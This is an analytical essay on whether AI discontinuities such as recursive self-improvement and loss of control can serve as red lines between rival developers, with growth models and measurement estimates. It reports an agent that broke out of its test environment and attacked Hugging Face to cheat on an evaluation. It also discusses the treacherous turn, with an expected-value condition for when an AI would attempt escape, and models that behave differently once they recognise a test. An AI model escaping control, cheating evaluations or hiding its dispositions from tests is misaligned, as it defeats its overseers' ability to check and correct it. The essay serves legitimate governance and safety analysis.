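# AI discontinuities that become visible only after they are crossed

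## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In discussions of AI risk, a discontinuity is a point where the behaviour of AI systems changes in kind, or where their rate of change shifts abruptly. Discontinuities matter to AI governance partly because they might serve as stopping places. Suppose two rival companies or states are building ever more capable AI. Each would rather stop short of some dangerous point than see either of them pass it. But no court or government has authority over both, so neither can force the other to stop, and neither wants to stop alone. They need a line, meaning a limit that both agree, openly or tacitly, not to cross. An argument with roots in several parts of the literature holds that the discontinuities most worth stopping at are ones that nobody will recognise in time, so any usable line has to sit earlier, at a point with nothing special about it.

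The two rivals have real counterparts among AI companies and states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases the position of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: the company will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but it cannot do the job alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a rougher arrangement between states, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side deters the other by threatening to disable its AI projects. It also explains that enemies might want to stop at the same point because a rival's very powerful AI endangers a state whether or not the rival keeps control of it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence itself requires red lines that the parties can monitor, that they have clearly communicated, and that correspond to something the deterring side actually wants to prevent.

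### Focal points and the nuclear firebreak

Rivals who distrust each other, and who may barely be talking, often settle on the same line by using a focal point, an option that each party chooses because it expects the others to notice it too. Two people who have to meet in a strange town and can't contact each other will probably do better at the main railway station than at a café one of them likes. The station may be inconvenient for both, but it only has to stand out, and it helps a great deal if the town has just one.

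The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is the standard example from war. The economist Thomas Schelling devoted his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005), to it. He began from the fact that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years. The weapons' destructiveness explains only part of that, because by the end of the Eisenhower administration designers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. Some military planners thought the taboo on nuclear weapons shouldn't cover these small ones, but it did. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had complained in 1953 of a "false distinction" that the government ought to break down. Lyndon Johnson took the opposite view in 1964: "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon."

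Strategists called the gap a firebreak, meaning a conspicuous gap between two kinds of action that makes it easy to stop there. The dispute over the neutron bomb shows what they thought the firebreak was for. The bomb was designed as a very small weapon that would kill with radiation while doing comparatively little blast damage. Its opponents worried that, because it was so mild, commanders would be strongly tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were off limits, and that it would then be hard to say why the next size up was different.

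So a visible difference in kind helps rivals in two ways. It gives them the same place to stop, because they can settle on "none" without negotiating, whereas a limit such as "only small ones, only at sea" would take a lot of negotiation. It also makes a breach obvious. Schelling's lecture gives an example from the Korean War, where the difference in kind was a border. American aircraft did not attack airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing sorties started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft coming from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The touchdown seems to have had no purpose except to keep the rule visibly intact.

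The comparison with AI has limits, because the nuclear taboo covers exploding a weapon in war, which takes an instant and which the whole world notices. A line for AI would mostly cover building something over months inside a company's data centres. Schelling also thought that much of the uniqueness of nuclear weapons came from people perceiving them as unique, and that each further year of non-use added to it. Perhaps people could build up a similar convention around a point in AI development that starts out unremarkable, though Schelling had reasons to distrust lines that mark only a difference of degree.

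### The two feared breaks

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back to I. J. Good in the 1960s. The worry is that each round might come faster than the one before; AI that merely helps with research is not a discontinuity. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines the runaway version, an "intelligence explosion", as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same again, faster and better, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. The interviewers put this definition to 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewers invited 182 people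 and found some participants through other participants, so the results are not a poll of the profession.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down AI systems when they want to. It comes in degrees and doesn't require a jump in capability. A company that never tries to shut a system down doesn't find out whether it could. The two breaks are connected because faster research would leave people less time to understand and control AI. In 17 of the 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found some version of the fear that AI development would outrun people's ability to do either.

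### The argument in seven steps

1. Restraint without an enforcer needs a line whose crossing is visible at the time. If one side could cross unnoticed, the other has to reckon that it may have done so already, and has a reason to press on.
2. The available measures of AI capability mostly rise without a natural break.
3. The likeliest real breaks are rapid self-improvement and loss of control.
4. People recognise these only afterwards.
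5. Recognition then comes too late to support restraint, because one side has pulled far ahead or because nobody can undo what has happened.
6. So the line must sit upstream, on a proxy. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the thing one wants to limit, and an upstream line is one that the parties expect to reach before the danger itself.
7. No point on the proxy is special, so the line is arbitrary: no change in the thing measured singles out its exact place.

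The second step is plausible for most of the measures in use. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can take any value. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed tracked progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and one, at a frontier company, remarked that if the trend held, you could put the arrival of 40-hour tasks on a calendar. That is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't identify a natural break, because nothing in particular happens at 40 hours. The step still needs the word "mostly", because the same researcher believed in a "bootstrapping level", a set of thresholds, such as whether a model can evaluate its own answers, beyond which human time would stop holding research back. If that is right, there is at least one natural break to look for. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 forum post about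 the tipping point between harmless and dangerous AI, lists seven properties that might matter, including breadth of capability, opacity, computing power and a system's awareness of its own place in the world. The author expected grey areas in which danger increases steadily, and set no thresholds.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, compares the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). The driver knows the edge is getting closer but doesn't know where it is. His draft treaty therefore intervenes early, by banning training runs above a certain amount of compute. A commenter on the 2022 post asked for a wide safety margin for much the same reason, and added that some actors will try to cross any line regardless.

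The fifth step does not follow from the fourth, though, because people who recognise a crossing only afterwards may still have time to turn back. The fifth step holds only if the detection lag, the time between a crossing and the relevant parties agreeing that it happened, is longer than the time in which they could still turn back. A two-month lag is harmless if the change takes ten years to play out, but possibly fatal if it takes three months. The argument therefore needs a claim about speed as well as one about visibility, and its defenders turn to models of how AI research might accelerate to support it.

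Moving the line upstream also has drawbacks. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but isn't the harm people fear. A former employee of a frontier company said that a line set too early could handicap beneficial work, while one set too late is useless when people need it.

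A proposal published on 30 November 2026 had both difficulties. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to share these limits and that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Lower is better, and researchers call its logarithm pretraining loss. Altman and Brockman did not give a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for a breach. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but somebody would still have to turn that criterion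 into a perplexity value.

### Three meanings of "only afterwards"

The fourth step carries most of the weight, and it can mean three different things.

"Visible only after they are crossed" can mean that the change could have been measured at the time, but nobody measured it, or only the company concerned did. This could easily happen with self-improvement. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. A rival would then learn of a crossing late because it had no access to the models. Reporting duties and inspections could shorten that delay, if the parties accepted them.

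It can also mean that people measured the change and then disagreed about what they had measured. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman then announced that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the popular name for the moment when AI outruns human understanding, and that Elon Musk wrote much the same. Others called the incident a marketing stunt. Everybody could read about the break-out, but they still disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed. Giving the threshold a famous name doesn't settle the question either. The Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, had been discussed for decades, yet OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*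 (2025) describes the popular version "whooshing by" while daily life carried on. A definition agreed beforehand, and someone both sides trust to apply it, might help with such disputes.

In its strongest sense, "only afterwards" means that the crossing can be known only from later events. People can measure the temperature accurately on the hottest day of the year, but they cannot know it was the hottest until the year is over. A burst of fast AI progress may be similar. Whether it reinforces itself or dies out depends on the following months, and better measurement during the burst would not reveal the outcome sooner. Loss of control may also be like this, if only a failed attempt to correct a system can show conclusively that people are no longer able to.

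Only in this last sense must the line be drawn upstream of the break. If the problem is missing measurements or missing agreement, rivals could work on those and might eventually be able to draw a line at the break itself. Even in the last sense, warning is possible though certainty is not, just as someone on a scorching afternoon in late July can reasonably guess that it is the hottest day of the year.

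### Where the main positions part company

People who expect warning signs dispute the third step or the fourth. Some doubt that there will be a break at all. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats the first artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, so that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. One of the frontier-company researchers in the interviews also expected self-improvement to be gradual and observable. Others grant that there will be breaks but expect smaller failures to come first. The gradual view does not provide a natural stopping place. If progress is smooth throughout, any stopping point is arbitrary, so the seventh step holds even though the third is false.

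Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, rejects the gradual picture. He thinks several discontinuities have already happened, more are coming, and present trends in AI behaviour could reverse, perhaps suddenly. His view supports the idea that discontinuities occur, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone can spot one in time, because we would expect people to identify them in retrospect if the fourth step is right.

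Scher agrees that it is necessary to act early, but concludes from the uncertainty about where the discontinuities lie that development should stop now or very soon, rather than at some later point on a scale. The seventh step applies only partly to an immediate stop, because everyone can identify the present. Advocates of speed limits can accept the first five steps but disagree with the sixth, because they would limit how fast capability grows rather than the level it reaches.

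Five of the researchers interviewed clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI has taken over AI research, to a fixed threshold. One sceptic of fixed thresholds predicted that any set in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Transparency avoids the need to choose a number, but two rivals without an enforcer cannot make reporting mandatory. If they agreed to report voluntarily, they would still have to decide what news should make them stop.

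## Why a start of rapid self-improvement may pass unnoticed

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that Good only implies the loop in which each machine designs the next.

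The self-improvement loop could start well before the arrival of the ultraintelligent machine, the moment Good's account seems to give us to watch for, because the loop needs only AI that is good enough at AI research. Good also wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow such a machine, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress could slow down even after AI takes over all of AI research. Rapid self-improvement therefore starts if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder, and not simply when research is fully automated, though that is probably the most conspicuous milestone on the way. Nobody can tell whether this has happened just by looking at who does the work.

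### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", gave the best-known argument that people will not recognise the approach of very powerful AI. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that then began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students didn't react to the smoke or report it, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributes this to people trying to look calm while they check how others are reacting, when the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it,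 so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs of an approaching AI breakthrough, but that people will be able to dispute all of them until the breakthrough itself. Some people once thought that a computer would need progress towards general intelligence to become chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier than they had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

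Yudkowsky picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often experts are right. His essay is also about the arrival of general AI, and a self-improvement loop might start earlier or later. But his point about common knowledge still applies, and it matters more for rival companies than for the students in the smoke experiment. A company that sees signs of such a loop has little reason to stop unless it expects its competitor to acknowledge them too.

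Part of the essay has aged. Yudkowsky thought that fear of embarrassment would keep respectable people quiet until very near the end. But in September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warned that an explosion might come soon. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so there is little risk of embarrassment in agreeing with it. People may now feel free to warn of an explosion, but they still haven't agreed on what would count as one. A note in the same paper concedes that it is "tricky" to define an explosion precisely enough to detect one, and leaves that to future work.

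One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey fire alarms because they have drilled since childhood, and that with training they might learn to respond to some "semi-arbitrary" advance in AI. Such an advance would be similar to the arbitrary line in the last step of the argument.

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares chimpanzee and human brains. The two are very similar, though the chimpanzee's is about a quarter of the size, and the human brain has no extra module for being very clever. Someone who could examine only the brains would struggle to say at what point between the two a society of these animals would end up walking on the moon. The page concludes that AI might cross a threshold in the same way, and that the automation of AI research could make this happen "quietly in a lab".

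The comparison makes it plausible that a smooth change in one quantity can have very different results on either side of some point. It is weaker as an argument that we would fail to notice crossing that point, because AI companies constantly test their models, whereas nobody was testing our ancestors. Whether the tests would help depends on what a self-improvement loop looks like in its first months, which we need some mathematics to work out.

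### A growth model with no jump in it

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought, contains a toy model of AI improving its own software. Suppose a company has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the company's software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and later doublings keep getting shorter, so that in the model efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. Research gets harder in both cases, and nobody could tell them apart during the first two months.

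Economists have a general version of this, which they developed to study innovation. Let S be the level of AI software, roughly how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dS/dt = c · L^λ · S^(1−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

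(dS/dt)/S = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. If hiring stops, the last term drags the growth rate down as software improves, so a company has to keep recruiting just to maintain its pace. Once AI does the research, L is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour from the same chips. Substituting S for L and gathering the constants into a gives

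(dS/dt)/S = a · S^φ, where φ = λ − β

φ (phi) is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If φ is above zero, every improvement in software raises the rate of progress. If it is below zero, progress gradually slows. If it is exactly zero, software improves at a constant percentage rate.

Suppose that at the moment AI takes over research, it does exactly as much work as the people it replaces. Research labor L, the software level S and the growth rate are then the same just before and just after the handover. Only the later path of the growth rate changes, because it used to depend on hiring and now depends on S. In practice the handover would probably be smoother still, since AI takes over research task by task.

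However, a company could make the handover less smooth. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define full automation as AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that this would make software progress about 8 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. If that happened overnight, everybody in the company would notice. But they expect weaker systems to arrive earlier and make some of the easy gains first, which would spread the change out.

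A large one-off speed-up doesn't show whether φ is positive. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling after automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, so progress fizzles out. Software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year, which they reckon is roughly how fast AI capacity grows today from software, chips and spending combined.

### How precise a measurement would have to be

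In the growth model, the time software takes to double from any level S is proportional to S^(−φ). Each doubling starts from a level twice as high as the last, so it takes 2^(−φ) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the lengths in months are:

| Doubling | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0 | φ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
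| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

With φ = 0.2, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 6/(1 − 0.87) months, or about 46 months, after which the model gives no finite answer. With φ = −0.2, software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

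The infinity should not be taken literally. Ord shows that growth can reach it only if the generation time, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. If that time stayed fixed, progress might still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite. The 46 months are better understood as the time by which some factor outside the growth model must have begun to determine the pace of progress.

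Telling the left column from the right one by the end of the second doubling requires precise timing, even though that doubling takes 5.2 months in one and 6.9 months in the other. Suppose an observer already knows that φ is either 0.2 or −0.2, and that the errors in timing the two doublings are independent. To get the answer right 19 times out of 20, the observer needs to time each doubling with a standard error of about 6%, or eleven days in six months. Measuring the level of software instead doesn't make this easier, because after 11.2 months it has risen fourfold if φ is 0.2 and 3.4-fold if φ is −0.2.

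Public measurements are far less precise than this. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to a standard error of around 26%, more than four times too large, even for an average over eleven years of data. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold progress a year, for the early training of small models, to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. These rates correspond to doubling times from 20 months to less than 4.

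This comparison is a bit unfair to the people measuring, because much of the spread comes from disagreement about what to count. An observer can tell whether the second doubling was shorter than the first even with an inaccurate measure, as long as it is off by the same proportion both times. A company with complete records of its own experiments could probably do much better than outsiders who piece together published results.

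Even when progress is measured consistently, good ideas arrive irregularly, so one lucky discovery could shorten a doubling by a month even when φ is negative. There is also no agreed unit for S. Some improvements let a company run the same AI for less money, while others let AI do things it couldn't do before, and Chan and colleagues admit they are unsure how to weigh one against the other. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about how long the same doubling took.

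Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Chan and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. This change is much bigger than the one in the table, yet they judge that AI's contribution to research hasn't reached the level an explosion would need. Companies were also buying far more chips over this period. To separate the effect of self-improvement from that of spending, an observer would have to know the inputs to the research as well as its results.

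Outsiders may have even less evidence that rapid self-improvement has begun. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. It could therefore be accelerating inside a company while economic statistics and the public's experience of AI showed nothing unusual.

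The measurement gets much easier with time. After 23 months, software has improved 32-fold if φ is 0.2 and about tenfold if φ is −0.2, a difference that a competent observer would not miss. On these numbers, the start of the loop does pass unnoticed, but the observer still has 23 of the 46 months left in which to act. The example therefore supports the claim that people recognise the break late, but not the claim that they recognise it too late.

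That second claim holds only if the doublings are faster or the signal is weaker. Every duration in the example scales with the first doubling, so if that took one month, the clear signal would come after about four months and the model would break down within eight. The signal is very weak on Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, where φ comes to only 0.05 and each doubling is about 3% shorter than the one before. They assume that software had been doubling every three months, and an eightfold speed-up would cut that to about eleven days. The second doubling would then be about nine hours shorter than the first. People in the company would almost certainly notice the speed-up, but they could not tell from those two doublings whether progress was accelerating.

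### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β rather than the difference φ. The ratio is above 1 exactly when φ is above 0. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and researchers can estimate it from the years in which people did the work.

The most cited estimate of r is Epoch AI's for image recognition, about 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists other Epoch estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. It gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress if people did nothing to slow it.

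Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lower it to 3, because in their scenario the compute for experiments stops growing. They lower it again to 1.7, because researchers would lose the easy gains that each new scale of hardware used to offer, and finally to 1.2, because easy ideas will be scarcer by 2030. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

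This estimate is only as reliable as each of its adjustments. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. If they had used 1.7, with the other adjustments unchanged, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1, the border between an explosion and a fizzle.

The 2026 work hasn't moved the estimate of r clear of the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives φ = 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates come from years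 in which computing power grew quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra chips, which would make r too high. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after the main training, which would make r too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the returns from cheaper AI and from more capable AI separately, and the condition for an explosion is again a value above 1.

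Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, they compare two Claude models that are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers said the company's AI made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9% a point if the older model had helped them little or not at all. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the acceleration isn't self-sustaining yet. But they also think the return per point is rising, and the last few points could have added much more than 9% each even if the average over all 16 was 9%.

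These attempts reveal a weakness in the argument that the start would pass unnoticed. If r can be estimated while people still do most of the research, a well-informed observer could forecast before full automation whether an explosion was likely, though with wide error bars. Observers currently lack the data to do this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI as a researcher, and only rough ones for their spending on staff and experiments. This is the mildest sense in which a break is visible only afterwards, and companies could largely fix it by publishing the numbers.

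Better measurements couldn't remove the uncertainty completely, because r can change. It has to fall below 1 eventually, since there is some limit to what a given set of chips can do, and nobody knows how far away that limit is. Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of research until the parts it can't speed up limit overall progress. So a perfect measurement of r today would show which way progress is heading, but not how long that will last.

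### Whether a shortage of compute would slow the loop

The most serious objection to this account is that research needs chips as well as researchers, because testing ideas about AI means running experiments. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for compute. In the growth model, that would weaken the effect of extra labour and could push φ below zero.

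Davidson and Houlden allow for a mild compute bottleneck. They give labour and compute equal weight, which halves the exponent on labour, and they assume that more of one can always partly make up for less of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far one can replace the other. In its baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so the self-improvement loop could run on a fixed stock of chips. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, and extra labour may be of little use without a proportional increase in compute. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

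Eth and Davidson think that a limited supply of chips often doesn't prevent AI research from speeding up. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could concentrate on methods that need little compute, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

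The reply about cheaper experiments is weaker than it looks because better algorithms also make frontier models cheaper to train, as Chan and colleagues note. A company can use the savings to train bigger models, and if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, it then needs bigger experiments. Extrapolating from small experiments is a better answer, but so far it has missed some things that matter. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Researchers who tested it only on small models might well have underrated it.

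A company could settle much of this by randomly giving some of its teams more staff and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such a trial but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or twice the compute.

If compute is severely short from the start, software alone will not cause an explosion, so there will be nothing to miss. If the shortage becomes severe only later, progress could accelerate for several doublings before compute runs out, and early measurements would look the same as if the acceleration were going to continue. Two rival companies that saw their doublings getting shorter would have to decide whether to stop before they knew if the acceleration would last.

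## Why loss of control may show only when correction fails

A self-improvement loop eventually shows up in the pace of progress, so observers can detect it just by waiting. Loss of control may leave no such trace, because people can lose the ability to correct an AI system or shut it down while nobody is trying to do either. Philosophers call a property that shows only when tested a disposition. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. Similarly, a car's brakes may stop working on an empty motorway without the driver noticing until the next junction.

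Drivers can avoid that surprise by trying the brakes at low speed. Similarly, a company could shut down its AI systems once a month to check that it still can. If every trial were as demanding as a real emergency, the detection lag could not exceed a month. So control being a disposition isn't enough to make its loss invisible. The loss stays hidden only if people don't run realistic trials or the trials mislead them, and the reason for this depends on how they lose control.

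### What an observer could date

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This makes loss of control a disposition, but the word "reliably" makes it hard to say when the loss occurred. In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition, read literally, already covers a coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases.

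Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they take from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a price on. Eight of those 12 were bounded and four were strict.

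An accountant could identify the day the damage passed $1.4 billion, but people may have lost the ability to prevent that damage long before then. Stix and colleagues want their scale to capture both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, yet they use the same cost estimate for both. The scale therefore can't identify a system that has done little harm so far but that nobody could stop.

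They acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no clear starting date. They also describe an earlier stage, a "state of vulnerability", which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. In this stage, an AI system has or could get enough capability, access and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as something sets it off. People grant access and permissions on particular days and can record when they did, but nobody has a similar record of when the system became capable enough.

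The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An observer might be able to date the first condition, for instance if a system started running on servers that its developer couldn't reach. The second condition is a forecast about attempts to regain control that people have yet to make. After a week of failed attempts, it might still be unclear whether control was gone for good or could be regained at a high cost. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities may interact in ways that nobody understands well, so people could agree on thresholds and still struggle to tell when a model had crossed them.

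Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over machines is only one means for people to get what they care about, and it may not be enough, just as a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest. Control in this sense has levels, and one group may have it when another has lost it.

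With this definition, an observer would first have to specify whose control and which goal, such as a city's ability to feed itself, and then look for when attempts began to fail regularly. This would produce many dates, some of them identified late, since Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways people fail to sense what is going on. They also think that such losses of control have long been possible, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause them. Rivals could hardly use loss of control as a stopping point unless they first agreed on a list of goals.

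### Good behaviour while the system is weak

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known way trials can mislead people, the treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak AI system cooperates, and does so more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals, which need not have changed. *Treacherous Turn*, a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that an agent that can't yet resist being shut down has a reason to appear friendly, and loses this reason once it can resist.

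A gradual change in capability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI system's attempt to escape human control would succeed with probability p. By the system's own goals, success is worth V, failure is worth nothing, and continuing to cooperate is worth C. The attempt then has a higher expected value than cooperating if pV is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/V. As the system improves, p may rise gradually for years while the system's behaviour stays the same, because the behaviour changes only when p passes C/V. Someone who saw only the behaviour would have no trend to extrapolate from.

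The turn can happen even if the system has hidden nothing. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it is helpful and makes money, because that is the only way it can achieve the goal. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more completely. Its good behaviour was sincere until then, so even a perfect lie detector would have detected no deception.

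### What a passed test can show

In the version with concealment, a system has to tell tests from real use at least some of the time. Today's models can often do this. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they use it.

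There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about being in a test reduced models' covert actions, while removing this reasoning could increase them. A model may therefore look safer partly because it has recognised the test. *Xeno-Interpretability* also cautions that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it.

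Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has recognised that its actions there have no real consequences. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models' estimates of the chance that they were being tested ranged from 15% to 55%, even when their instructions described real use. Bad behaviour in such an experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it believed those instructions.

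Developers can count how often a model mentions that it seems to be in a test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

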